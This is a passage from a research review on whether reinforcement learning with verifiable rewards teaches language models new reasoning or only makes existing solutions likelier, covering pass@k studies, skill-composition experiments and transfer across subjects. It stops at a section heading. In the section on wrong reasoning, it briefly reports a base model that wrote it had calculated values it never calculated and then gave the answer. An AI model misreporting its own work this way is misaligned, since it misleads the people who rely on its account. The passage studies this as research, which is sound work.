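If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only an 8% chance in a group of eight training rollouts. GRPO therefore usually provides no learning signal from the problem. Training on other problems also makes the model rely more on its most common methods, and a rare method that works only on this problem may disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that during RL, models lose the ability to solve problems like this one, whose correct attempts seldom appear in small groups.

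Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL for 20 passes over the MATH training set and tracked which of 976 problems from other tests it could solve. Before training, the model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and the other 265 never. After two passes, it solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

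Some of these changes are chance. If training had no effect, a problem's only success would be equally likely to fall in either model's 256 attempts, so going from no successes to one is almost no evidence that training helped. Five successes would all fall in the trained model's attempts only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 gained problems, the trained model solved 21 only once and only 3 at least five times. The starting model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. Chance alone would also produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is real, but the evidence for new solutions is weak.

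Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average single-attempt accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By then, the model already solved most of the training problems on at least seven of eight attempts. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining and argue that a fall in pass@256 can't show that RL taught nothing, because overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model also learns something new.

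Training only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder tests. GRPO would get no training signal from such groups, but this method gives every wrong attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it to the others. That makes the sampled mistakes less likely and shifts probability to other answers, including correct solutions the model hasn't found yet. However, the starting model could already solve some of the selected problems occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, so part of the improvement may come from preserving rare solutions that the model already had.

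### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Large values of k also reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the answer within 1,024 attempts. A model that had narrowed the range would do better. RL makes a model's answers less varied, so the model may make fewer lucky guesses even if it reasons just as well as before.

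In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each solution three times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the RL model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the base model. It was much less apparent on MATH-500 and the AMC, where the base model soon finds sound solutions, and there was no gain on Minerva.

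Some of the base model's correct answers look more like recall than luck. One problem asks how likely it is that an octagon with corners randomly coloured red or blue can be rotated so that all the blue corners land where red ones were. Qwen2.5-32B counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners, but the right counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model reached the correct final answer with three wrong counts. In a problem about a tetrahedron, it set up faulty formulas, wrote that it had calculated the values, and gave the correct answer, 104, without calculating anything. Both problems are from 2024, so their answers could have been in the model's pretraining data.

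It can be hard to judge whether a solution is sound. Yue and colleagues present an AIME solution by Qwen2.5-7B as an example of correct reasoning. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. A strict grader would reject this solution even though its method is right. Such grading would lower the base model's score more than the RL-trained model's if the base model makes more slips. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but their curves depend on grading by an 8B model.

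Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. The starting models also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. In the hand-checked GSM8K problems, the RL model had a sound solution for 23 of the 25 it solved, about the same proportion as for the base model. Wen and colleagues have good evidence that high pass@k on AIME overstates the base model's reasoning, but that evidence comes from one pair of models.

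They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Sound attempts then get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.46, and unsound ones about −0.36, so training makes sound attempts more common. The theorem explains how RL can improve reasoning without anyone checking the steps, but it applies only if the model already produces some sound attempts. It gives no reason to expect RL to produce a kind of reasoning that the model never samples.

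### Longer training

RL may also need longer training to find new solutions. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its attempts varied. They report that the trained model succeeded every time on some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the released ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They focused on puzzles that the ProRL paper had identified as hard for the starting model. Four of the study's authors had also worked on ProRL.

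Given enough attempts, the starting model matched the trained model on nine kinds of puzzle. One was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On a hard version, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds, including a colouring task with 20 points, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts shown. On three more, the starting model overtook it. When the task was to count the legs of a group of animals, for instance, the trained model solved 28% of problems in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

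Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. The first version gained 36 and lost 163. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, as one would expect if RL adds most where a model has had the least practice. Some of the losses in mathematics are probably problems that the starting model had solved only by guessing, since random guesses would almost certainly hit an AIME answer within 8,192 attempts. NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, has since described the method's gains as reaching a plateau.

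Wu and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO's RL method, using the same dataset for both. On Minerva, the RL model led with one attempt per problem, 40.8% to 36.0%, but the SFT model led with 256 attempts, 66.9% to 55.2%. SFT maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six tests, while RL reduced it on four. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

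The best evidence that RL can add new solutions by itself comes from artificial programming problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of problems that the starting model fails in every one of many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes the same sudden change on individual hard problems in ordinary RL. GRPO makes such jumps likely because it gives a lone success in a group an especially large advantage, which makes another success likelier. A jump therefore shows that the model found a working solution and learned it quickly, but not whether the solution was impossible beforehand or just extremely rare.

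In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) report that many hard problems stay unlearned even when some of the model's attempts are correct. Updates from these problems have little in common with updates from the rest, and the reasoning in their solutions doesn't generalise, so a model may reach the right answer in a way that doesn't help with other problems.

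### Help with unsolved problems

If RL can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, a teacher can provide a first correct solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 to 43 problems that the model barely solved or just failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to those problems, then ran GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's new level.

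Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three tests, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. That is a far better balance of gains to losses than in the studies of plain RL.

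The experiment doesn't show how much RL contributed to this, because no run used the teacher's solutions without RL. The 20 to 43 solutions are very little data, but they may be enough to change how a model sets out its work or when it stops.

The starting scores are low enough to suggest that responses often ran out of space or gave the answer in the wrong form. Qwen3-8B solved 12% of the 2025 AIME in 256 attempts, whereas Li and colleagues found that even the base version solved 55% of a set of AIME problems in 224. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition solutions, solved 10%. Training could fix either fault and make many "unsolvable" problems solvable without any new reasoning. Plain RL alone raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, slightly more than the curriculum did. The paper also gives two different single-attempt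 scores for the same model on MATH-500, 63.9% and 46.1%.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that a teacher-guided curriculum made it possible to use RL on problems that had gone unsolved in 64 attempts. Both studies suggest a practical way past the limit that Yue and colleagues describe, but neither refutes their claim about RL alone, because the first success came with outside help.

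### New solutions and reliable ones

The dispute confuses two questions: whether a solution had a realistic chance of appearing before training, and whether the model now produces it reliably. Sampling can't fully settle the first. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual 95% limit. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would fail all 256 attempts more than a quarter of the time. In these studies, a "new" solution is therefore one that was too rare to appear in a given number of attempts before training.

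*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) studies 20 released RL models, all trained from models that already wrote long reasoning. It divides the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts. The first comes from finishing before the token limit, the second from being right more often once finished, and the third from solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part is reduced by the problems that only the starting model solved.

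With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models had trained under limits that the starting model seldom reached. At those limits, they gained 3.2 points on physics problems from being right more often and 0.2 from finishing more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. This figure is probably an overestimate, because a problem counted as new after only eight failures. Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, and 3.5% held up. All but one of 109 decisive steps checked in the RL models' solutions also appeared in the starting models' attempts.

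For the models that researchers can examine, the evidence favours the access account, which says that RL mostly makes existing solutions likelier. That gain matters most when nobody can check the answers, because a user then can't tell which of 256 arguments is the correct one. With a program that checks answers, the user could instead run a weak model hundreds of times and keep the attempt that passes. Deduction also depends on getting nearly every step right, so greater reliability at familiar steps can let a model complete long chains of reasoning, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues.

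A model can become more dependable without learning a new rule of inference. The model that went from 12% to 96% on graph colouring may have become more reliable at checking each pair of connected points. Pass@k also doesn't measure how general the improvement is, because both models attempt the same problems under the same rules. A model could become perfectly reliable at graph colouring and still fail if the prompt instead required connected points to have the same colour.

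### New mathematics in 2026

AI systems have also produced mathematics that nobody had published before. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Recall can't fully explain either result, because neither answer was known. But the results don't show which stage of training supplied the ability. A model could have learned the necessary steps in pretraining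 and become reliable at them through RL, or RL could have taught it something new. Finding out would require testing the same model, as it was before RL, on the same problem with the same tools and at least as many attempts.

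## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to combine skills in new ways?

To control what a model knows before RL, some researchers teach it skills they have invented. They teach two operations, f and g, separately, then ask for g(f(x)), which means applying f to x and then g to the result. Suppose f removes repeated neighbouring letters and g appends a reversed copy of the text. Then f turns "tiheass" into "tiheas", and g turns that into "tiheassaehit". In the opposite order, the answer is "tiheasaehit". A model that has never seen the two operations together can't have stored the solution. It also can't memorise every combination in advance, since 25 operations make 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 triples.

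Pretraining text is full of nested functions and sums in brackets, so a model may already know how to evaluate them from the inside out before RL. Success on g(f(x)) therefore shows that the model can combine these two operations, but not necessarily that RL taught it how to combine operations.

### Nested string functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems that each used one function, with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other.

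They compared three kinds of second-stage training. One was rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct attempts.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | Not above RL |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

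After RL on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. If combining functions only required getting each one right, it should have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it couldn't combine them. RL on pairs largely fixed this and also improved accuracy on combinations longer than any in training. Accuracy still fell faster with length than errors on individual functions would predict. Based on those errors alone, a model that solves 64% of pairs should solve about 51% of triples. However, some functions make the string much longer (one puts every letter in double angle brackets), which makes later steps harder.

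Rejection fine-tuning failed even though, like RL, it trains a model on text the model wrote itself. Training on this on-policy text explained much of RL's advantage in the mathematics experiments, but here it wasn't enough to teach the model to combine skills in new ways.

With repeated sampling, the advantage of RL depended on how hard the problems were. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up when given more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. On problems with five functions, a model trained with RL on one- and two-function problems increased its lead from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they used problems that the base models could already solve.

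Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, also classified the responses to three-function problems. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the failures ignored the combination, for example by working out only one function, and over 35% misread the nesting. Afterwards, no response ignored the combination, and most errors were mistakes in a single function.

These labels suggest another explanation. The first stage gave the model 116,000 examples in which it applied one function and stopped. Llama was already trained on plenty of code with nested functions, so RL may have undone a habit of stopping after one function that the first stage created. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help show whether it could already combine them.

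The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues gave a model basic training in both string functions and Countdown, after which it solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised that to 20%, and RL on both single functions and pairs raised it to 35%, though neither run included Countdown. A model with the same RL on strings but no Countdown training failed completely. The gain can't be a general benefit of RL, since RL on single functions produced so little improvement. It could still come partly from practice in writing longer answers.

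### Combinations left out of training

In the string experiment, harder combinations are also longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, kept the length fixed and removed a particular pattern. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, but left out puzzles of the form A/B + C and the four-number patterns built from it. For instance, making 4 from 9, 3 and 1 requires the form A/B + C (9/3 + 1).

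The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to use the missing patterns, mastering the three-number version first and the four-number versions later. Before training, it could write expressions of this form but rarely did so for the right puzzle, even when given far more attempts. RL therefore seems to have taught it when to use the pattern. However, one puzzle can have several solutions. For example, the numbers 8, 2 and 3 make 7 as 8 + 2 − 3 and also as 8/2 + 3. Unless Park and colleagues removed such puzzles too, RL could have unintentionally rewarded the missing pattern directly.

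Some combinations stayed difficult. When the 1.5B model divided one pair of numbers by another, it was right 88% of the time. When it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three, it was right 61% of the time. The gap was smaller for the 7B model (91% and 80%). In the second case, the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the divisor. A model with a fully general ability to combine operations wouldn't depend so much on the order in which it writes them.

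Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied combining remembered facts with facts in the prompt, which is closer to everyday use. They invented thousands of biographies. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the editor's business partner is and what that partner's occupation is.

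One copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on about 181,000 of these mixed questions, scored 90% on familiar sequences of relations and 76% on new sequences of familiar relations. On sequences with a relation that no training question had used, it scored 18% in the main results and 8% in an appendix. Another copy, trained only on questions that used memory alone or the prompt alone, scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same three tests.

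RL on 12,800 mixed questions then nearly doubled the second copy's scores on all three. It hardly helped models that had started with similar scores after a little SFT on mixed questions, and models that had learned only one of the two skills didn't generalise well either. The second copy's gain from RL persisted at 512 attempts, but for a model fine-tuned on mixed questions, the gain had disappeared by 32 attempts.

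Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates new combinations only when a model has mastered the parts. But the parts in their study were fairly large. Questions that used only memory or only the prompt already required chains of two to five relations, so the second copy had plenty of practice at following a chain. RL had to teach it to switch between memory and the prompt partway through.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and tests combinations that appear in neither the SFT data nor the RL data. It describes a reasoning trace as a sequence of reusable modules, which the model learns to select and recombine through RL. However, not every benchmark of this kind shows a gain when models get many attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), where models turn new instructions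 such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions, RL mainly improved the first answer and made little difference with more attempts.

### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew what it had seen in pretraining. The data consisted of strings made from 20 symbols, with rules for expanding a symbol into a longer string or contracting a string into a symbol. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps, in random order. In RL, it had to reduce a long string to the one symbol it came from, using no more than 256 tokens.

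The hardest problems needed more single steps than could fit in one attempt. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to go straight from "bae" to "a" and to make several independent replacements at once. A program checked every step against the rules, and most of these shortcuts were valid, although the reward depended only on the layout and the final symbol.

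This is stronger evidence that RL taught the model something new than a rise in competition accuracy would be, since nobody had shown the model a shortcut. But the token limit made the problems unsolvable. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have reached the same symbols one step at a time. RL gave the model a shorter way to apply the rules, and every conclusion it reached already followed from those rules.

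Abdulsalam and colleagues also explain why rejection fine-tuning did worse. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the two correct ones had an advantage of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58. If an invalid shortcut appears in one correct rollout and four wrong ones, its advantages sum to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong rollouts and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the correct one.

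Shortcuts appeared reliably only if the model had often seen several contractions in a row during pretraining. Another model saw contractions about as often, but they were more scattered among other steps, and RL didn't improve it much.

The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on circuits of logical gates. They gave the gates meaningless names and used SFT to teach only the removal of one gate at a time. On four levels of circuits too long for this method, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems in 16 attempts after RL. Before RL, it rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't be repeating fixed strings.

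It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X" correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, though RL had never required this shortcut and SFT had never demonstrated it. An xor is true only when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false and the expression depends only on X. This is the closest any of the composition experiments comes to showing a model derive a new rule from rules it already had. However, the test covers only nine circuits, and the new rule closely resembles the ones that RL did require.

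### Experiments in which the parts did not combine

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested language models on operations on lists, trees and other data structures. A single-operation problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which leaves [2, 5, 4, 3].

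RL on single operations made Qwen3-4B-Instruct better at them but barely helped with sequences, particularly when insertions and deletions alternated. RL on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences and also helped with single operations. Two other models showed the same pattern. The gap between the two kinds of training was largest for a task that splits into branches and merges them again. Every model was nearly perfect on that task's single operations, but the accuracy of the model trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero as problems grew.

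He and colleagues prove that a low error rate on single operations guarantees little about sequences of them. Errors add up over the steps, and the guarantee weakens further if a sequence leads to situations that are rare in training, such as a list shortened by several deletions. Conversely, a model that usually completes sequences correctly must usually get the first operation right.

*OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics. It distinguishes three kinds of problems: exploratory problems are harder versions of familiar ones, compositional problems combine two skills, and transformative problems need a different strategy. After RL on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

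Neither result contradicts Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed after RL on single functions. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is harder to reconcile with their work, because its RL problems did require composition. The paper trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. A composed problem chains several of these together. RL on chains of three to five problems brought no improvement unless the SFT data had included chains of two.

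The likely reason is the size of the jump in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, and their starting model could already solve about 5% of triples. At that rate, more than half of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went directly from single problems to chains of three or more, and used groups of eight. If the model almost never solved such a chain, GRPO had almost no successes to reinforce.

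Another of their experiments shows that a few correct answers may not help if they are guesses. They taught one model only to work forwards through the operations, which is a poor method for finding an unknown starting number. On longer problems of that kind, it scored 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after. A random guess among 11 numbers is right 9% of the time, so the rewards probably went mostly to lucky guesses. A model that had learned to work both forwards and backwards improved from 47.0% to 95.7% over both kinds of problem, mainly because RL taught it which method to use for which kind.

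Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report the most negative result for RL. Their models had to work out a program from examples of its input and output, using 119 basic operations on coloured grids. After SFT on one-step programs, GRPO produced no successful two-step programs. In Yuan and colleagues' problems, the prompt states which functions to apply and in what order. In Ma and Anand's task, the model has to find the right pair of operations among as many as 14,000, so early successes are much less likely.

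SFT did teach composition in this setting. With 250 two-step examples in the data, success within 64 attempts rose from 0% to 33.6%, spread over 139 pairs of operations. The examples had to require both steps. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically doesn't, for instance, because rotating it by half a turn, which is one basic operation, gives the same result. The 8B model solved 0.6% of the two-step problems when the examples had such shortcuts and 18.3% when they didn't. RL after SFT raised success within 64 attempts by about 2 points, but it made no difference from 256 attempts onwards and didn't extend the skill to three steps.

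### When composition appears

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Study | Learned before RL | Rewarded in RL | Test | New combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs | Other functions, greater depth | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Arithmetic from pretraining | Puzzles without one pattern | The missing pattern | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains within memory or prompt | Chains across both | New sequences and relations | Yes |
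| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Runs of single steps | Problems too long for single steps | New problems, greater length | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Chains of 3 to 5 | New chains of 3 to 5 | Only with pairs in SFT |
| He and colleagues | General pretraining | Single operations | Sequences | Hardly |
| *OMEGA* | General pretraining | Two skills separately | Both together | Rarely |
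| Ma and Anand | One-step programs | Outcomes of programs | Two-step programs | No |

Whenever RL succeeded in teaching a model to combine skills, the reward depended on combining them. Training on the separate skills was never enough, however well the model learned them. The model also had to solve some of the composed training problems by real reasoning before RL could make it reason that way often. This explains why starting with pairs of skills worked but starting with chains of three to five did not, and why a search among thousands of programs failed.

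The component skills must also be reliable, partly because errors compound when skills are chained. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which trains a model on answers assembled from its own answers to smaller problems, varied the model's initial success rate at navigating a single room. A model that started at 79.9% on one room averaged 19.4% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms after training, while one that started at 99.4% averaged 80.9%. If errors were independent, a 79.9% success rate per room would give an average of about 25% on these routes, so errors within single rooms could account for most of the first model's failures.

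In these experiments, RL therefore extended abilities the model already had. It took the model from combining pairs to combining triples, or joined two kinds of chain that the model already knew. None of the studies shows RL creating the ability to combine skills from nothing, and pretraining makes that hard to test in a large model.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary verifiable problems by joining two of them so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. The table shows average accuracy on chains of three problems after RL on the original problems and after RL that included these pairs.

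| Model size | RL on original problems | RL with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains fit the conditions well, because the reward required composition, the test went only one step deeper than training, and the models were good at the parts. The gains are weaker evidence that RL taught composition, because models without training on pairs already solved 40% to 70% of the chains. A small rise in reliability on each problem would also explain much of the improvement. A model that solves each of three linked problems 74% of the time completes about 40% of the chains, and one that solves each 88.5% of the time completes about 69%. Training on joined problems may raise reliability simply since they are harder, and fewer of them are too easy to give a training signal.

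## Do gains in one subject carry over to others, and why?

Deduction works the same way in mathematics, law and medicine, so a model that learned it from mathematics problems should also improve in other subjects that require it. In earlier experiments, RL on mathematics raised scores in science and planning, and RL on ScaleLogic's problems raised scores in mathematics and science. Studies that cover more subjects have found losses as well as gains.

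### Released models compared with their starting points

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released RL models with the models their developers started from. They used 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

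Gains carried over between mathematics and programming. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. But models trained on either subject or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge tests.

To combine tests of different difficulty, Hu and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two models within each test and then pools the results. It works with odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If RL raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the odds go from 1 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Over several tests, the pooled ratio is

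odds ratio = Σ w × R × (1 − B) / Σ w × B × (1 − R)

where R and B are the accuracies of the RL model and its starting model on a test, and w is the number of problems times the number of attempts at each. A ratio above 1 means that RL helped, and the test estimates whether chance could explain the difference from 1.

However, the average gain of 2.87 points depends on two models from one family, Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30 and 25 points in their own subject. Without them, the average becomes a loss of 0.2 points. The model that gained 30 points was trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which solved only 0.5% of a set of easy programming problems, while the smaller 3B version solved 67.3%. The 7B model must have been answering in the wrong format, so most of its improvement on that test is not evidence of better reasoning.

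The losses come largely from LegalBench, a large collection of legal questions. The same 7B model improved on six of nine tests outside programming, and its GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. But its LegalBench score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, and its average on those tests fell by 23.3 points. No other score fell by more than 8 points, so LegalBench must account for over 40% of the weight in that average.

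### Training on one subject at a time

Hu and colleagues also ran their own training, which makes causes easier to identify. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO three times, each time on 40,000 problems from a different subject. The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
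| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

After training on mathematics, accuracy rose by 3.1 points in mathematics (odds ratio 1.19) and fell by 1.8 points elsewhere (odds ratio 0.93), both statistically significant changes. Still, the model improved on eight of the 12 tests outside mathematics, including six of the seven in programming. The largest loss was on FinBench, a finance test, where accuracy fell after all three kinds of training and most after training on knowledge questions. The difference between mathematics and finance therefore can't fully explain that loss.

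Training on knowledge questions raised the rewards on those questions by 71% but significantly lowered accuracy on the knowledge tests. Law, medicine and finance may have too little in common for practice in one to help with another. General deductive skill would help in all three only when the difficulty is drawing conclusions from the text, and many of these questions depend on knowing the facts.

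Hu and colleagues conclude that RL transfers poorly whatever the starting model. But when they used it to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other subjects, and both gains were significant. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. The model couldn't have learned medicine from mathematics problems, so it must have become better at using or presenting what it already knew.

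Gains from SFT can also carry over between mathematics and programming. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long programming solutions, its AIME score rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% it reached after training on mathematical ones.

### Mathematics improves after almost any training

Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the "puzzle" set mixed 36 other kinds of puzzle. Each cell gives accuracy at the first and last training steps.

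| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% → 66% | 11% → 20% | 21% → 30% | 2% → 6% |
| Science | 42% → 63% | 10% → 37% | 22% → 26% | 2% → 4% |
| Logic | 36% → 61% | 8% → 22% | 21% → 98% | 3% → 6% |
| Puzzles | 40% → 58% | 11% → 29% | 20% → 33% | 2% → 29% |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but mathematics training barely improved puzzle scores. The second result counts against the idea that mathematics training teaches general deduction. The puzzles need no outside knowledge, so a model that had learned general deduction should have solved far more than 30% of them.

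The rise of 18 to 26 points in mathematics is weak evidence of transfer, because random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same test by 21 points. A rise of that size need not involve any new reasoning. In science, the models trained on mathematics and logic still ended below the 25% expected from guessing, so their gains may come mainly from giving a readable answer more often.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, less science and few puzzles. If so, RL on any subject could help the model use the mathematics it had already learned, but it could learn to solve puzzles only through RL on puzzles. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't measure what the pretraining text contained.

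### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

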